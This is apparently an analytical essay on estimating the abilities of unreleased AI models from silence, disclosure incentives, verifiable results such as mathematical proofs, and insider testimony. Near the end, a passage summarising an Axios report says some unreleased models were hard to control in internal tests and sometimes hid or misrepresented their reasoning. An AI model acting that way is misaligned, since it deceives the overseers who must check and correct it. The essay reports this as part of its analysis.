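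The scores are uncertain, however, and a two-point difference between K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro may be partly luck. To allow for this, Epoch draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every model's score for each sample. If the open model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having caught up. This rule favors open models, since one can count as level with a closed model that is probably better.

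Between January and late May 2026, the average gap by this rule was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to exceed the closed model's. The average difference was eight points by either rule, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The four-month figure depends on a choice between reasonable rules, but readers could easily mistake it for a direct measurement. A similar Epoch analysis in October 2025 found an average gap of three months since the start of 2023.

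Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with unpublished questions, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public benchmarks. The analysis also covers only models with enough public test results, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models. If the best unreleased model is seven points ahead of the best released one, the best open model trails the best model overall by about 15 points instead of eight.

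The same method could measure the public-internal gap if outsiders had scores for private models on the same scale. The gap would be how long a private model's score went unmatched by any public model, so outsiders could measure it only after a public model reached that score. Until then, the time elapsed is another lower bound on the gap.

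## What silence shows

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, inferred from a lack of new papers that the West was working on an atomic bomb. He knew the field well, having discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak two years earlier that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he came across some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its own nuclear research.

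He was right. The editors of Physical Review, an American journal, feared that German scientists would use American research to build a bomb, so they had decided to hold back relevant papers. According to APS News (2024), the journal published them in 1946, after three leading physicists debated the timing by letter. One of the three, the editor John Tate, described the papers as "voluntarily withheld from publication during the war".

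Flerov's inference worked because physicists had been publishing on fission regularly. Suppose a group of laboratories publishes an average of two papers a month, at random times. The chance of six months without a paper is e⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000. If the group averages only one paper every six months, the chance is e⁻¹, or 37%, so the gap is weak evidence of secrecy. The analysts who took missing evidence in Iraq as a sign of concealment had no comparable record of regular publication.

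The sudden stop also had few innocent explanations. Many physicists had left their usual research for radar and other war work, but that should have reduced the number of papers across physics. It could not easily explain why papers on one of the field's most exciting subjects had stopped appearing.

A second clue was that American physicists had not reacted to Flerov and Petrzhak's own discovery. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, recalled that "the complete lack of any American response" helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way, according to Ptak, a dealer in old science books. This was weaker evidence than the missing papers, because scientists often ignore a foreign paper, even an important one.

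Flerov could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. They did not achieve a chain reaction until December 1942 and had no bomb until 1945. The Soviet government recalled him from the front in 1943, after its intelligence services had confirmed that the American project existed.

### Why silence can look like bad news

Flerov needed a record of earlier papers to interpret the silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that silence can be revealing even without such a record, through a process called unravelling.

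Suppose five AI companies each have a private model, and the models would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test. Investors know these five scores but not which company has which. Each company wants investors to think its model as strong as possible. It can publish its score at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie, because investors can check. If nobody publishes, investors assume that every model has the average score of 60. The companies with 80 and 100 then gain by publishing, which lowers the average of those that remain silent, and so on:

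| Step | Scores still unpublished | What investors assume about a silent company | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Only the worst company has no reason to publish, and investors know its score anyway. Companies and investors who can both follow the reasoning will arrive at the last row immediately, without going through each step. Milgrom's later review, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), calls such situations persuasion games, in which sellers provide verifiable information to influence what buyers do.

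The test scores of public AI models fit this theory fairly well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of the 13 AI companies it examined had published tests of their flagship model's capabilities. If a company launches a model with scores on nine of the ten tests that its rivals report, outsiders can reasonably suspect that the model did badly on the tenth. The company could have run that test cheaply, and its customers can run it now.

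However, the scores are less credible than the theory requires. Only two of the companies published the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score high without being very capable.

### Why good models may stay unannounced

Unravelling can stop early if publishing hurts the company that does it. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory, such as the help it gives competitors. Suppose publishing a score hurts each of the five companies as much as a 15-point drop in investors' opinion. The companies with 80 and 100 still publish. So does the one with 60, because publishing leaves it with 45 and silence would leave it with 40. But the company with 40 stays silent, because publishing would leave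 it with only 25, while investors assume that silent companies have 30.

If the cost of publishing is 25, the company with 60 stays silent too. Investors who assumed the worst would then put all three silent companies at 20, although they average 40. If the cost is more than 40, nobody publishes. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's result that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold for disclosure. Verrecchia later found that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does a company more harm.

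Publishing can also become less harmful to a company over time, for example once competitors have found the same method. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu suggests that this could link the paper's theory to research on why companies report some figures late. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A few months without a paper on a promising method would then be poor evidence that the method had failed, or that DeepMind had found something extraordinary, because the embargo might be delaying the paper.

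Even if disclosure is free, silence is ambiguous when the audience does not know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this to explain why managers might withhold information that would not affect the company's future earnings. Suppose there are now ten companies, two with each of the five scores, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The five that have not done so cannot publish a score, and their models average 60. The tested companies with 60, 80 and 100 publish. The other two can hide among the five untested ones, because the average of all seven silent companies is

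(5 × 60 + 20 + 40) / 7 ≈ 51

A company that knows its model scores 20 does much better by saying nothing. Investors cannot punish it for its silence without also punishing silent companies that have nothing to hide.

Dye's explanation applies even more strongly to unreleased models, because outsiders often don't know whether a model exists. A company can prove that it has a remarkable model by publishing a result, but it cannot prove that it has none, so outsiders can't tell an honest denial from a false one. A company that wants to conceal its strength can therefore pass for one that has nothing, just as weak companies do in Dye's account.

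### People who are not suspicious enough

Unravelling also depends on the audience drawing the right conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game much like the example of the five companies. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player, the receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

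In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1. In the experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. For example, if senders withhold every 1 and 2, the right guess is their average, 1.5, but a receiver who ignores the sender's choice to stay silent will guess 3.

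Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they were responding sensibly to the receivers' mistake. Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on what silent senders had been hiding.

People who estimate private AI capabilities seldom get that kind of feedback. They may learn what a company had only months later, or never. The game is much simpler than the AI industry, and investors with money at stake may be more careful than participants in a laboratory experiment. But its results suggest that many outsiders will treat a missing result as uninformative, especially if they have not recently been surprised.

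### Investors and regulators want different answers

In the laboratory game, the sender always wanted the receiver to guess high. But a high score on a test of hacking ability could help an AI company with investors and hurt it with regulators.

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. They point out that capability results help to sell a product, while results about risks could increase a company's legal liability. The other nine companies may have found something alarming, found nothing, or not tested for risks at all.

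This removes the worst case that unravelling depends on. Suppose that in the five-company example, the company with 20 stays silent to avoid disappointing investors, and the company with 100 stays silent to avoid alarming regulators. The two silent companies average 60, which is what outsiders would have assumed before anyone published. Outsiders who understood both motives could infer that a silent company's model was either unusually weak or unusually strong, but not which. Someone who considered only investors would guess 20, and someone who considered only regulators would guess 100.

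Some companies publicise dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A model that is too dangerous to sell also sounds impressive to investors. How a company weighs investors against regulators probably depends on how much it needs money and how soon it expects regulation, so silence can have different causes at different companies.

A company can also avoid the conflict by telling different audiences different things. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that AI companies increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. A company that has published nothing about a model may have described it in detail to a government, so the lack of public information is poor evidence that nobody outside the company knows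 about it.

### What AI companies have stopped publishing

AI companies have become less open about how they build their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it discloses. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, though this drop exaggerates how much less open companies have become.

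Much of the fall could come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025, replaced 55 with new ones and made several stricter. They also added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. Even so, seven of the nine companies they scored in both years did worse. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer, which also sells mainly to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

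Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline because they do not depend on how the index counts points. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

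A lost point does not always mean that outsiders have lost much. Meta had earlier disclosed that it used 16,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip but not the number, and lost the point. But it also disclosed that training had taken 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. This figure already combines the number of chips with the time they ran. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 35% utilisation, the training compute is

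7.38 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The number of chips alone would not have allowed this calculation.

Companies' explanations for withholding such figures fit Verrecchia's theory. Google told the index's researchers that exact figures for training compute "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially when combined with other details. If disclosure does the most harm to companies with the most valuable methods, secrecy about training might be a sign of strength. The models that probably used the most computing power came from companies that disclosed very little about it, which gives this idea some support.

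Some companies with weaker models were as secretive as the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points for information about computing power, and neither did Mistral or the image-generator company Midjourney. An outsider could not have told from these scores which of the four were training the strongest models. IBM and Writer earned all nine points, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

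Sometimes a company seems silent only because outsiders have missed what it published. Six of the 13 companies did not submit a report, so the index's researchers searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent search separately. On average, out of 100 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators and missed information that they had found for eight. Some of the agent's other finds were irrelevant, so an expert still had to check what it found.

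Companies may also be silent because nobody has asked them. When Stanford CRFM first requested reports from companies, for its 2024 transparency index, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

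A refusal to answer a direct question is usually more informative than silence, because the company has at least considered the question. It is less informative if the company gives the same refusal whatever the answer is. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators, so outsiders could not tell which of the 27 answers would have surprised them. By contrast, Physical Review had held back only the papers relevant to a bomb, which let Flerov work out what the secret was about.

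## What the results of unreleased models show

AI companies sometimes announce results from models they have kept private. Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have done this repeatedly, mostly in mathematics. Outsiders can't use the model, but they can often check the result without trusting the company. For example, if a company says its model has found the prime factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying them together.

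A checkable result is a lower bound on what the company can do. The model, with whatever help it had, was good enough to produce this result and may be much better. The result alone does not show what it cost, how many other attempts failed or how much people helped. It also does not show whether the model is good at anything else, or how far a user could trust its next answer, since the company may have discarded many wrong ones.

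### From six problems to 4,000

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The technology site The Decoder reported that three former medallists graded its written proofs. The contest's organisers had chosen the problems, so OpenAI could not pick ones that suited its model, and outsiders knew how many it had failed to solve.

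Outsiders also learned from interviews that the model was general-purpose and could work on a problem for hours. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, it answered that it could not solve the hardest problem instead of making up a plausible proof. This is encouraging evidence of its reliability, but only one case. Critics complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's design, training data or costs. They also could not learn much about it by testing GPT-5, which came out a few weeks later. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quoted a team member as saying that the two models were unrelated and that OpenAI had no plans to release the Olympiad model for months.

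In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had solved them but not published the answers. OpenAI thought that five of the model's proofs might be correct, though its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that experts have to review such proofs to confirm this. The rules did not allow human help, but The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way and had not kept clear transcripts. The researchers later found a way to get similar results without intervening, but had tested it on only one of the proofs.

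In August OpenAI announced ten results on problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the results to an internal version of Astra, a model that the company has since released. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had attempted without success. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems.

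OpenAI published the number of attempts with its next and much larger release, in October:

| OpenAI's announcement | Problems tried | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | Perhaps 5 | About 50% |
| Ten results, August 2026 | Not disclosed | 10 | 2%, if the rumour is right |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372, some only in part | 9% |

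The success rate fell between the Olympiad and the October release, although the models were improving, because the problems became harder. The Olympiad problems were for school students, who have an average of an hour and a half for each, while no mathematician had solved the problems in the October release. Success rates are therefore useful for comparing two models only if both tried the same problems.

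Companies choose which results to announce, so these examples probably show the models at their best. Security incidents in 2026 also revealed abilities of unreleased models, without the companies selecting which results to show.

### What the 722 manuscripts imply

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate is

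372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, fully solved. For another 27%, the model had solved special cases. Counting only the full solutions, the rate is 5.9%.

With 4,000 attempts, luck hardly affects the figure. If the problems were a random sample of a larger collection, the model's success rate on the whole collection would probably be between 8.4% and 10.2%. But the rate depends on how OpenAI chose the problems. Leech and colleagues found that the solved problems included 90 from a list of 500 that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, so the model solved at least 18% of that list, about twice its overall rate. They also recall that OpenAI mentioned a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement.

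The figure also does not show what OpenAI could achieve by trying again. Suppose the model has a 9.3% chance of success on every attempt at every problem. With ten independent attempts at each, it would solve

1 − (1 − 0.093)¹⁰ ≈ 62%

of them. Now suppose that it always succeeds on the same 372 problems and always fails on the rest. Ten attempts would still solve only 9.3%. A single attempt at each problem would give the same total in both cases, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. OpenAI can find out by running the model again.

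The cost per result is easier to estimate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each one on which it made progress. This is cheap for work that specialists had tried and failed to do, and OpenAI could easily afford to repeat it on a larger scale.

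People seem to have helped the model less than in February. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But a prompt can contain a good hint, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning.

The results cover most areas of mathematics, so the model is not a specialist in one of them. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. The results don't show whether the model is equally good outside mathematics. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist who was deeply impressed by the release, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, although he expected that people who understood the new ideas would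 find uses for them.

### Errors and computer-checked proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 others, so 17 of the 722, or 2.4%, had known faults. This is a lower bound on the number of faulty manuscripts, because four days is very little time to read 722 papers.

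The manuscripts depend on each other, so an error in one can undermine others. One of the most important manuscripts addresses whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new results from the release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the conclusion would have an 86% chance of being established (0.95³).

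A computer can rule out such errors if somebody translates the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics that checks whether every step follows from earlier ones. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems, and by November the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, put the share at about 45%. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, but it probably describes the same proofs, since many problems have more than one manuscript and 162 is 44% of 372. For the rest, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

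People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the problem mathematicians wanted solved, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof. One manuscript proves that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had long been unable to rule them out. The paper is 199 pages, but the Lean statement of its result takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function.

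In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He wants mathematicians to study the arguments until they are convinced themselves. Such understanding matters greatly for mathematics, but much less for estimating what a model can do. An outsider who knows that the theorem is true and that the model proved it has a lower bound on the model's abilities, even without understanding the proof.

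### The Riemann hypothesis

The theorem about the zeta function was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which places all of the function's important zeros on a single line. It had been open since 1859. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who thought nobody had imagined proving the weaker theorem without also proving the full hypothesis. Mathematicians' expectations about the order in which results will be proved may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will prove next.

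Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code before he had written a paper. A computer can check a proof of this length, though no human could.

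Some news coverage was unclear about which model had done the work. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) called it "the firm's Claude chatbot", which readers could easily take to mean the product they use. Companies often give a private model and a public one the same name, but a result from the private model is weak evidence of what the public one can do.

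The proof is a lower bound on what an expert and a private model can do together. Most of the October results needed only one prompt, so they are better evidence of what a model can do alone. An outsider can't conclude from the two announcements that Anthropic's model was stronger than OpenAI's, because Alpöge may have contributed crucial ideas and Anthropic may have used far more computing power. The proof's length suggests that Anthropic did use far more. At about 500 tokens a page, the finished text alone would be 125 million tokens, while Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took between 1 and 20 million, including the model's reasoning.

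The announcement gives only the latest date by which Anthropic had this ability. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said "I just could not live if I waited even longer", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). He had evidently kept the proof to himself for a while. One of the withdrawn manuscripts in OpenAI's release is dated 18 September in the company's repository, so OpenAI's model was proving theorems at least 18 days before the public heard about them.

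### A result without a method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in encryption methods that internet users rely on. Both had already told the US government. Outsiders cannot check the result. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and did not name the algorithms.

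According to the statement, the weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and everyone should move to those standards sooner. Post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key methods such as RSA, Diffie-Hellman key exchange and elliptic curves, so the weaknesses are probably in one or more of these. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA, but that leaves many possibilities. When the NSA corrected SHA without explaining why, outsiders could compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Here, the recommended replacement differs from the old methods in almost every respect.

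The companies' plans are stronger evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously. They are moving their systems to the new encryption standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. Changing encryption in a hurry is expensive and risky, so a company would be unlikely to do it for publicity.

The Record, a news site that covers cybersecurity, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency considered the discovery new and valid, and that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use. This provides some confirmation, because the agency does not sell AI models and a company testing its own model might mistake a known weakness for a new one. But the agency had learned of the discovery from a US government briefing, and outsiders do not know whether it reproduced the result. Its confirmation also covers only the mathematics, not how much of the work the models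 did.

Outsiders still can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. Suppose an attack on some cipher used to take 2¹²⁸ steps, and a new method needs only 2¹¹⁰. Cryptographers would call this speedup of about 260,000 times a major discovery, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years. If the new method needed 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would finish in two weeks. The companies say the weaknesses pose no "immediate threat to the public", which Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took as a strong sign that no catastrophe was near. The phrase easily fits the first case, but it could also fit the second for as long as nobody else knows the method.

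Outsiders also cannot estimate the cost or the amount of human help, because the December statement gives no information about either. Anthropic was more open in July, when it announced cryptographic weaknesses that it had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Willison noted that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens, and that its researchers had told the model to stop looking for easy findings and do proper research. The December statement also does not say whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, within a few months of each other, a third company with a similar model could probably find them too.

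In principle, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove such a result without revealing its method. For example, a friend might claim to see a difference between two balls that look identical to you. You hide the balls behind your back, swap them or leave them as they were, then show them again and ask your friend which you did. After 20 correct answers in a row, you would be convinced that the balls differ without learning how, because someone guessing would have only about a one in a million chance of getting them all right. Cryptographers can similarly convince a sceptic that a valid mathematical proof exists without showing it. The joint statement doesn't include a zero-knowledge proof. It would have hidden the method but not the claim, and the companies did not want to reveal even which algorithms were weak.

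### Who made the discovery

A model may deserve less credit than the company suggests, even when the result is correct and public. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. In early October, nobody yet knew what the new system did.

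Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the discovery and called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, according to Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the team had been sharing this work with Claude while using the model for research.

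The agents may have found the system independently, since other people can search the same databases. Claude may instead have got the idea from the Copenhagen team's conversations, but Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists could not read them. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people at Anthropic had guided the search more than the company suggested.

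The enzyme system exists whichever explanation is right, but what its discovery shows about Claude depends on how much experts guided the agents. If the agents chose where to look and recognised what they had found, Anthropic has a model that can make discoveries in biology. If experts told them what kind of pattern to look for, the achievement is closer to a very fast search. The result sets a lower bound on the combined abilities of everyone and everything that contributed. Outsiders can apply that bound to the model alone only if they know what the people did.

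Copying is a smaller worry with the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no known earlier proof that Claude could have copied. Human guidance is as hard to rule out as it is in biology. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not who had the idea. The prompts and the agents' logs would help settle the question, but the companies usually keep those private.

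## Testimony from people inside the companies

Employees of AI companies can use the private models and read logs that outsiders never see. Some talk about them to journalists or to friends at rival companies, and a few speak publicly under their own names. They can also describe things that outsiders could never work out from a proof or a chip count, such as whether the company intends to release a model. Outsiders usually can't check what an employee tells them, so they have to judge how much that person knows and why they are talking.

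### What inside access is worth

In an essay for Redwood Research, Buck and Anders tried to estimate how useful employees' private information is. Buck compared taking a job at a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where he would learn whatever its staff normally learn, with having a crystal ball that told him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He asked how large n would have to be for the two to be equally useful to him in helping AI turn out well. He guessed 2.5 months, similar to the median guess of the company staff he had asked, but he was not very sure and wanted somebody to do a proper survey.

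Buck knows more than most outsiders because he talks to company researchers all the time, follows the rumours, and occasionally hears what seem to be leaks of important secrets. A legislator without such contacts would probably gain more than 2.5 months from inside access. The figure measures how useful the information is, so it does not mean that private models are 2.5 months ahead of public ones.

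Buck and Anders think that employees' biggest advantage is in safety work. Employees know how their company shapes a model's character, which problems turn up in training, and how their colleagues react to signs that a model is misbehaving. Buck and Anders consider early knowledge of what models can do less important, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. They rank knowledge of secret algorithms last, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, which suggests that the leading companies are not hiding many important methods.

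There have been exceptions. For example, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws show how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text.

Buck and Anders expect employees' advantage to shrink at first, then perhaps grow much larger once AI does much of the research. A company that is well ahead would be under less pressure to release its best model, and its staff might gossip less. Companies may also shift toward selling finished products, such as research assistants, which reveal less about the underlying model. Progress would also be faster, so even an unchanged advantage of 2.5 months would mean more.

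### The Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were "far more powerful" than the public ones, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The article reported that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it. It also reported that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models, and even whether to stop training new ones.

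OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the unreleased models were much stronger.

The article did not name the models, give test scores, or say when the companies had built the models or how far ahead they were. One employee might call a model far more powerful if it was six months ahead of the public one, while another might use the phrase only for a gap of several years. Readers also could not tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves, since people can be familiar with a debate about a model without having tried it.

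Mills cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's mathematical results as evidence of the models' power. These were already public, and they are better evidence than the interviews because anyone can check them. Mills's sources were more useful on the companies' plans. If OpenAI or Anthropic stops releasing its best models, outsiders can no longer use past release lags to estimate the gap between its public and internal models, and that gap will grow every month.

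Official descriptions of private models can be just as vague. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, although its staff were using this one heavily. The sources in November may have been describing a newer and much stronger model, or they may have used stronger words than Anthropic would for a similar improvement.

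The Axios report does not directly contradict Buck's estimate of 2.5 months. Buck was asking how much useful information he lacked, and he already hears many of the rumours that reached Axios. His essay also seems to predate the report, since the latest unreleased model it mentions is Mythos. But if Axios's sources are right, the essay's claim that employees learn about new capabilities only slightly before outsiders looks doubtful. A wider gap would fit the essay's forecast that the gap would grow as AI sped up research.

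### Researchers' predictions about internal models

Axios did not say how it chose its sources. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) used a more systematic method for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers to an interview in August and September 2025, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

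One question was what companies would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a more complicated answer, for example that it would depend on the company.

The participants' most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In 10 interviews, participants said that companies have limited computing power and must choose between serving customers and doing research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make research the better use. The main argument for release was money. A startup founder said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors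 growing revenue.

These are predictions, so they are evidence about companies' incentives, not about any existing model. With only 20 answers, the true share who expected secrecy could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, even if the sample had been random. It was not, and people who had thought hard about the subject may have been more willing to take part. The abstract gives a different count, with 17 of 25 participants expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. Even if all six complicated answers count as expecting this, the total is only 16, so the two figures must use different definitions or readings of the interviews. An AI model, Claude, helped to classify the answers to the main questions.

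Some participants expected companies to sell weaker versions of a model and keep the full one for themselves. This has been the most accurate prediction so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell strong models while using stronger ones internally.

### What employees cannot see

Employees know only part of what their company knows, because companies restrict who can see each project. Buck and Anders estimate that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive, though the remaining gap may still be large.

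Employees know even less about their competitors. Buck had heard that when OpenAI was secretly training models to reason at length, it wrongly assumed that other companies knew the method too. An employee can therefore describe a private model accurately but be wrong about how far the company is ahead of its rivals. Insiders also misjudge their own products, as when ChatGPT's success in 2022 surprised the people who had worked on it.

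People can misjudge even what they experience every day. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people have not necessarily become better at judging their effect.

Companies use employees' impressions as evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR replied in May that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and its framing was a problem. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

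A small survey can easily miss a minority who know something important. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and none says yes. If 14% of all staff would have said yes, this result would still occur about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Counting a missing answer as a no makes the survey look more reassuring than it is, especially if the person who did not answer works most closely with the model.

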